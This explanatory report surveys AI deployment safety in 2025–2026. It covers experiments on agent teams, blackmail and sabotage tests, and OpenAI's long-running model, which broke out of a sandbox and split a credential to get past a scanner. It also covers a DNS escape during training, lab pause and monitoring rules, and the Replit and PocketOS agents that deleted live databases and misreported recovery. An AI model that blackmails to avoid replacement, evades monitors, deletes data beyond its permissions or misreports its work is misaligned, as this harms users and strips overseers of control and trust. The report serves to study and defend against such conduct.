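A deployer also decides how to divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one module. The comparison covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

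In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. These goals conflicted because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The safety score was the share of cases caught. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender with the conflicting goals of attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

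| Model | Points lost by the team on sepsis | Points lost by the team on news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it.

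To measure how much this mattered, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours.

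It is hard to fault any one agent's final act here. Each coder delivered its assigned module, and a coder that rewrites other coders' modules uninvited can also do damage. The plan did not assign anyone to check the whole program.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the "safety lead", with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, slightly above the single agent's. On the news task, it recovered 8.5 of the 12 points lost. Appointing a safety lead without the specification raised the score by 26 points on sepsis but by less than 2 on news.

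Several more obvious remedies did not reliably work. The gap mostly remained when agents reviewed each other's modules, whether or not they were told to look for safety problems. It also remained when every coder was told in its prompt that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This fits the idea, prompted by the Kunduz strike, of naming one person to answer for an entire deployment, although the experiment involved only AI agents.

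### The same setting with different models

The opposite experiment keeps the plan fixed and changes the model. In a test Anthropic published in 2025, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

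Such similar rates across five companies' models could mean that the setting caused the blackmail. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. But according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test. The setting was therefore not enough to produce blackmail unless the model was also inclined to it.

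*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that changed only the training. Claude Sonnet 4 initially behaved badly in 22% of runs across three tests of this kind. Training it on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

A score of zero on the blackmail test is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Companies often rename their assistants, so a deployer's choice of name could affect how the model behaves.

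In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through new fictional scenarios, 20 times per model. In one, an agent objects to an AI laboratory's experiment and can secretly sabotage it. In another, a founder closing down a startup asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment the founder took from the company. In a third, an agent at an AI company finds evidence that a published safety result is wrong, and its superiors tell it to drop the matter.

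| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Tampered with the startup's records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

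Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, which may have made those models look worse. These adjustments cannot easily explain the startup results, though, because the team developed that scenario largely while testing Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 tampered with the records in only 2 of 20 runs.

No model was worst in every scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for nearly all the secret sabotage but tampered with records less than a third as often as DeepSeek V4. A company that chose a model based on one scenario could badly misjudge how it would behave in another.

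### Why neither experiment can give the plan's share of the harm

Another of Lynch and colleagues' tests changed a single sentence in the prompt. They asked a model to label transcripts in which a second model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the model that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. With this version, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they told it that developers would use the transcripts labelled "compliant" for this training instead, the rate was 3.3%.

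With the first version of the prompt, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The sentence's apparent effect therefore depends on which model is tested, from decisive with Opus 4.8 to harmless with Gemini. The transcripts were about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often raise objections, so other subjects might have affected other models more.

The plan and the model interact when the plan's effect depends on the model. The table shows how this affects any attempt to divide the blame between them, using an invented example. Its figures are harmful runs per 100.

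| | Limits not stated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 4 |
| Newer model | 8 | 2 |

Compared with the worst case, stating the limits prevents 36 of the 40 harms (90%), and switching to the newer model instead prevents 32 (80%). These shares add up to 170% because most of the harms occur only when the older model is used without stated limits, so either change would prevent them.

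Making both changes prevents 38 harms, but the number credited to each change depends on which is made first. If the deployer acts first, the limits prevent 36 harms and the newer model prevents 2 more. If the developer acts first, the newer model prevents 32 and the limits prevent 6 more. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

Voroshilov's main experiment fills in one row of such a table, and the 2025 blackmail test fills in one column. Voroshilov's experiment would correctly find that stating the limits prevents 36 harms per 100 runs with the older model and 6 with the newer one.

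In epidemiology, too, the shares of a disease attributed to each of its risk factors usually add up to more than 100%, as Levine explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006). Levine considers it meaningless to divide causation between factors that act together, and recommends asking what intervention is available.

Testing every combination helps but doesn't produce a general answer, because the factor that matters more can change with the task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested every combination with five models. On the sepsis task, the choice of model explained 5% of the variation in safety scores and the organisation of the work explained another 16%. On the news task, the figures were 24% and 6%.

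Averages can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of surrounding software. One kind splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, this setup lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across the whole study, the kind of software explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

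That small figure counts against any blanket claim that deployment matters more than the model. But it is small partly because gains and losses cancelled out, and Gringras scored answers to benchmark questions without varying things like permissions or staffing. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 pairings of models and agent software against malicious content, and reported results for each pairing without attributing them to either the model or the software.

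Levine's question about available interventions is easier to answer. The Hong Kong firm could add the missing sentence and the final check itself. It could also switch to another model, since the deployer chooses the model. The startup founder could do the same, but wants the records changed and so has no reason to state limits or pick a model that refuses. Unless someone else can supervise the agent, the investors' protection depends on how the model behaves.

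## How OpenAI and Anthropic review a deployment

An AI laboratory's staff and testers use a new model before customers do, but the safety reviews that laboratories have published mostly assess how dangerous a model's abilities would be after release. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted much stricter rules for running models internally during 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

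### Why tests and staff use escaped review

Many AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, have published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies. They differ, but common elements include testing models at set times and halting development if a worrying ability appears before the company has adequate protections against it.

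Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company checks whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. It does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, but the framework requires protections during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore train and test a High-level model without the protections that model would need for release.

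Capability tests also reveal little about a deployment plan. A typical test checks whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The result doesn't depend on which folders an agent can delete or who is watching it.

The tests were another gap in the reviews. METR lists full capability elicitation among the common elements, which means testing a model without underestimating what it can do. Testers therefore often switch off safeguards, as both companies did. But running a powerful model for many hours without safeguards is itself a deployment, and in some ways a riskier one than the release the tests are supposed to inform.

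In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers released models, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be very unlikely to reach that scale, though it could be a warning of one that would. The framework includes evading a developer's controls under "loss of control", but OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for that category as exploratory.

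By August, OpenAI was rewriting its older framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught.

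In one task, the model competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry.

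OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it.

The plan was partly at fault, because the model had received two conflicting instructions. But the contest rules did not permit it to break out of a sandbox. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on posting to GitHub. OpenAI's sandbox had seemed adequate partly because those models were not persistent enough to find the hole.

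In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the software that marked the answers. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so approving actions one at a time was not enough.

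Tests built for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to get round a restriction at each step. The chance that it tries at least once is about 5% over a 50-step task and about 86% over 2,000 steps. In real models, the chance probably varies from step to step, since they may be more likely to try once they are stuck.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

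- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because models had become worse at this during long sessions.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole session, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

With the new safeguards on, OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gave no figures, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay.

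Some of those low-severity cases are more worrying than their rating implies. In one, the model noticed that a resource was missing and started logging into other machines for no good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, its commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but this timed out before it could run. If OpenAI judged severity by the damage done, that low rating was partly due to luck.

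OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. An obvious weakness of the design is that when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the pause was a false alarm, and the user may be the person who most wants the work to continue.

The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* for pausing and for describing the failures in detail, but complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI did retrain the model, but better memory for instructions would not necessarily prevent the credential incident, in which the model knew about the restriction and deliberately evaded it.

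OpenAI also failed to apply the lesson widely enough. About a week before it published this account, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation that had no such monitor. Since the long-running model had been back in use for several weeks, OpenAI had probably built the new monitor before it restarted those evaluations on 7 July. A reviewer who had asked where else persistent models were running would have found those evaluations.

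### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. The intrusion was one reason for these measures. Another was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, at which its framework requires protections during development.

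OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful acts in the runs it covers, but covers only 70% of runs. If harmful acts are equally common in all runs, the monitor catches about 67% of them. Improving it to catch 99% of harmful acts in the runs it covers raises the total only to 69%, while extending it to every run raises the total to 95%. To find such a gap, a reviewer has to compare a list of everything the company runs with a list of what it has monitored, because the outputs of monitored agents would never reveal it.

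OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. If the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it summons the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this change, on-call staff saw an alert about agents using a message board and let the run continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so it will sometimes stop harmless work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

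Anthropic argued at the time that it did not need a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, Axios reported. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed several pauses of its own. It had stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Some of those tasks were still on hold. These pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, but they suggest that Anthropic's guardrails had not been sufficient either.

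OpenAI's new rules had their first serious public test on 20 September, with mixed results. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

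That was about two hours longer than the August rule seems to allow, assuming the alert counted as critical. At Kunduz, too, the warning came quickly compared with the time it took to stop the attack.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned instead to start a new run with more work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore responded to faults in both the containment and the model.

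OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch as the company's remedy for slow shutdowns. The switch connects to every research task that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, without relying on each researcher to write a stop function into their own program. The models' output also stops if the switch breaks down.

At Kunduz, the gunship lost its electronic link and the crew continued the mission. A rule like OpenAI's would have required them to hold fire. Such a rule is easier to apply in a laboratory, because stopping a training run doesn't leave anyone under attack.

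The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop the run or an automatic system triggers the stop. The switch would have helped in September if the delay was mechanical, but not in June, when the staff who saw the alert decided not to stop the run.

### Safety cases and a review at each stage

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because AI models behave in new ways as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

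A safety case for the September run might have included the claim that the agent could not communicate with anything outside the training environment. The evidence would have been the network blocks and the results of attempts to break through them. One assumption would have been that the agent could not send messages through the DNS service. A reviewer who saw this assumption written down could have asked whether anyone had checked it. The method helps much less if nobody thinks of the assumption.

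The *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires something similar for the models it covers. OpenAI must record why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must not deploy the model without further protections. After an incident, an investigator could use the record to see what the planners had believed beforehand, which was impossible in the Moscow theatre case.

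OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends review to the whole life of a model. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages. A model must pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
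| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it surrounds each model with three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the cluster blocks access to the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so staff can find weaknesses first. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts the security team and stops the work.

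OpenAI gives three reasons for such strict controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training or passed the reviews needed for release. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

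Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI used this replay method on the long-running model after something had gone wrong, and also uses it before giving staff access to a new model. Employees who use Codex must generally switch on a tool that identifies risky actions and sends them to the user for a decision.

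Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes the results and checks alerts from staff use for changes in the model's behaviour. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. After release, AI agents and human investigators search for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would.

OpenAI also promises to investigate any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. These rules could have made the May sighting of agents on the internet public before anyone was hurt, although "appropriate" leaves the company a lot of discretion.

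### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic describes its internal safeguards in public risk reports. An April update described how Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents by reviewing their records afterwards. The August report gave more detail and also covered measures that act sooner, such as isolating the most autonomous agents and automatically reviewing changes to company infrastructure before they take effect.

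On 31 August, Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of conditions. It says it follows them itself. Most of them answer a specific fault in the summer's incidents:

| Condition | Fault it answers |
|---|---|
| The test has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation | Anthropic and its partner did not know that a connection was open |
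| The model first tries to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision | OpenAI's agents had escaped through an unknown flaw |
| The tester confirms that each task can be solved in principle | Agents whose targets had gone offline went looking for others |
| Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits | None of the original prompts stated which systems were in scope |
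| The prompt gives limits as instructions, not as claims about the test | The prompts said that there was no internet access, which was false |
| A monitor that knows the scope watches each run and can end it | Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards |

The fifth condition is a small but useful change in wording. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" is false, and a model that discovers this has to guess what else is untrue.

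For the escape test, Anthropic recommends a second sandbox around the first and no internet connection. The tester tells the model to stop and report if it gets out of the inner sandbox, but the outer one should contain it even if it disobeys. A plan that prepares for disobedience is stronger than one that relies on the instruction alone.

The main conditions have some gaps. A task that was solvable at the start can become impossible later, as happened when the research model's target shut down after 24 hours. None of the conditions explicitly requires that the model have a working way to give up, although a broken exit command played a large part in the January intrusion. The monitor might end such a run, but letting the model end it first would be simpler. Anthropic also asks its partners to commit to the conditions but doesn't describe how it would check that they comply.

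The conditions apply only to security tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic was still preparing separate rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without the usual protection against hacking.

### Reviewing what a model learns from

A laboratory can also review the tasks it uses for training, which affect how the model behaves under every later deployment plan. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started earning a reward meant for honesty by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many caveats. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training.

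By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some were broken, and others rewarded cheating. Anthropic put the faulty tasks back into use only after fixing them.

It later tested what might have happened without such checks by deliberately training a model on 80 real sets of tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of several public Claude models behaved as badly in the same simulations. This is fairly strong evidence that careless training can produce such behaviour, but it does not show how much flawed tasks contributed to the real incidents.

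Automatic monitors correctly identified some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the tasks in use. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, much as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule.

### Who can say no

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions, so the group cannot block a release by itself. According to 日本時事新聞, the group may also examine decisions at each of the three new stages, but it is not required to.

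The leaders do sometimes refuse to release a model. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The conference would have been a convenient time to launch a model, so OpenAI probably gave up a real benefit by refusing. But refusals are easier to see than mistaken approvals, and outsiders cannot judge how often mistaken approvals happen.

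Outsiders can check even less about research and staff use. OpenAI publishes test results when it releases a model, but it may never release an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. In its October review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR could test the reasoning but not whether the safeguards worked as Anthropic described. To discover a gap like the one OpenAI admitted in August, an outsider would need access to the monitoring records and the list of runs that the monitor should have covered.

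A company could let an outside reviewer delay the move from research to staff use. This would slow the company down, and the reviewer would need a lot of confidential information. But an independent opinion is now hardest to get at the staff-use stage, which is also when a mistake can first reach the internet.

### What the rules still ask of the model

OpenAI relies more on a model's alignment as the model moves towards release. During research, the company does not trust alignment alone and tries to isolate the model. Once staff can use the model, it has access to the internet and the company's own code, because it would be of little use without them. Its alignment then has to prevent some of the harm that isolation prevented before.

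The decision to allow staff use therefore depends heavily on tests of how the model will behave. With the long-running model, those tests missed important failures, which OpenAI found only because access was limited and staff were watching. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is a good reason to expand access slowly. It also means that the first employees to use a model are still part of the test, so their permissions should be suitable for a test.

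Monitoring can make up for some of what the tests miss, but how well it works also depends on the model. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat, as the long-running model did when it split the credential. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. A plan that relies on supervision may therefore become unsafe when the deployer installs a newer model, even if nothing else changes. The deployer would then have to retest the monitor with the new model and reduce the agent's permissions if the monitor no longer catches enough.

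## A deleted company database and the duties of businesses that run agents

OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain a model whose behaviour worries them and build their own monitors for it. Most companies that run agents can do neither, because they rent the model, and often the software and servers around it, from other companies. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. Replit also hosts the apps that people build with the agent, and it is not obvious whether Replit or the customer had deployed it.

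### The deletion at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing Replit's agent by building an app with it. According to SaaStr's own account, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent ran some database queries that came back empty, then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had already declared a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters.

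Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands, said it had panicked, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more innocent explanation for the false claim about recovery, saying in a quote published by TechTarget that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The information did exist, since The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that covers "any database changes". Lack of access could explain why the agent was wrong about recovery, but not why it sounded so sure, and it has nothing to do with the freeze. The agent's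 talk of panic is also weak evidence, because it came afterwards, in answer to a question, and Anthropic's reruns showed how unreliable such accounts can be.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit gave the agent access to its documentation, improved its recovery tools and built a mode for planning with the agent without changing any code. Most importantly, it separated the development database from the one behind the live app. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the separation began as a beta version and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. Replit's 2026 documentation describes the separation as the normal arrangement for published apps. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can also restore a live database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

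SaaStr points out that none of this enforces a freeze. An agent could still ignore one, but it would now damage a test database instead of real records.

### Who was the deployer?

SaaStr set the agent to work on its own app, so it was the deployer. Replit supplied the agent, which would make it a provider in the language of the EU's AI Act. But Replit had also made much of the deployment plan:

| Part of the plan | What SaaStr did | What Replit did |
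|---|---|---|
| Scope | Declared a freeze in its instructions | Offered no setting that could enforce a freeze |
| Resources | Put real records into an app it was still building | Used the same database for development and live data |
| Supervision | Directed the agent without a professional developer | Let the agent delete live data without anyone's approval |

In a blog post quoted by PulseAugur, Replit wrote that its apps had until then used a single database for both purposes, so SaaStr was not the only customer with this set-up. SaaStr asks in its account whether this was "our fault", since it had never imagined such a set-up. It could have asked which database the agent was using before it loaded more than a thousand people's records. But under the test suggested by the Tempe crash, Replit is mainly responsible, because a more diligent customer who typed the same warnings would probably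 have lost the same data.

Both companies should count as deployers of the agent, each for the decisions it controlled. A reviewer who examined only the customer's plan would miss the database design, which was the main reason a disobeyed instruction led to a loss.

### A similar deletion in 2026

A better-documented case involving more companies followed nine months later. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. It used Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

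The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database with a single command. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the key only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. The command also deleted the visible backups, because Railway stored them with the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and customers arrived on Saturday morning at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

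Railway later recovered everything. Abdelwahab conceded in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that deletions on the company's website had a 48-hour delay, while the same deletion by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to deletions by direct command too. Crane said Railway offered no narrower kind of key. Abdelwahab said it did, but admitted that the key-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

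Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* that many people online blamed Crane himself. Both had a point, because PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could find it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Crane put off the question of the model's own responsibility, but it deserves an answer. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Searching unrelated files for a key is bad conduct whatever the key permits, and Anthropic is in a better position than any customer to train the model not to do it.

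The agent's written "confession" adds less than Crane thought. In it, the agent said it had broken a rule against destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing code. The command that deleted the database was not a Git command. A sensible person would have understood the rule's purpose, but a technical block on destructive Git commands would not have stopped the deletion.

### What Singapore asks of deployers

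Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is written for businesses like these. It is voluntary, though companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It sets out four main duties:

- **Limit the risks in advance.** A company should choose suitable tasks and restrict the agent's tools, data and independence.
- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** It should divide responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that nobody can reverse.
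- **Use technical controls.** It should test the agent before deployment, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
- **Help users act responsibly.** It should tell them what the agent can do and train them where necessary.

All four duties concern the deployment plan, and testing and monitoring provide evidence of the agent's conduct. The second duty would have helped SaaStr and PocketOS most, because it requires a customer and its suppliers to agree on who must stop an irreversible deletion. In both cases, each side seems to have relied on a protection that the other had not provided.

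### What the EU asks, and when

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties on deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, a business that uses such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
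- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if the system appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents.

The provider and the deployer share the duty of human oversight. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign that person and give them the authority to act, which the people who took MSF's first calls at Kunduz lacked.

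All but the last item concern the deployment plan. The last applies when the system's behaviour or results reveal a danger. It comes closest to judging the model's final act, but it still tells people how to respond. The provider must meet the Act's standards for the system itself, such as accuracy and robustness.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

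An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside them even then, because classification depends on use, and building an app or managing a database is not on the high-risk list. If a company told the same agent to rank job applicants, the system could become high-risk, and the company could take on a provider's duties for changing its purpose.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation would often be more relevant to a deleted database. Where it applies, it requires appropriate security, including the ability to restore personal data promptly after a technical incident. Accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach whether a person or an agent issued the command.

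### What a customer can find out

A business can plan around a safeguard only if it knows whether the safeguard exists. Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of several kinds of control in their 63 public documents:

| Control | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the agent's tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring records | 37 | 23 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 |
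| Recovery | 2 | 38 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The middle group is large because documents often mention human review or recovery without explaining it. A general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as partial unless the document said when the review happened and which actions it covered. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery because it does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

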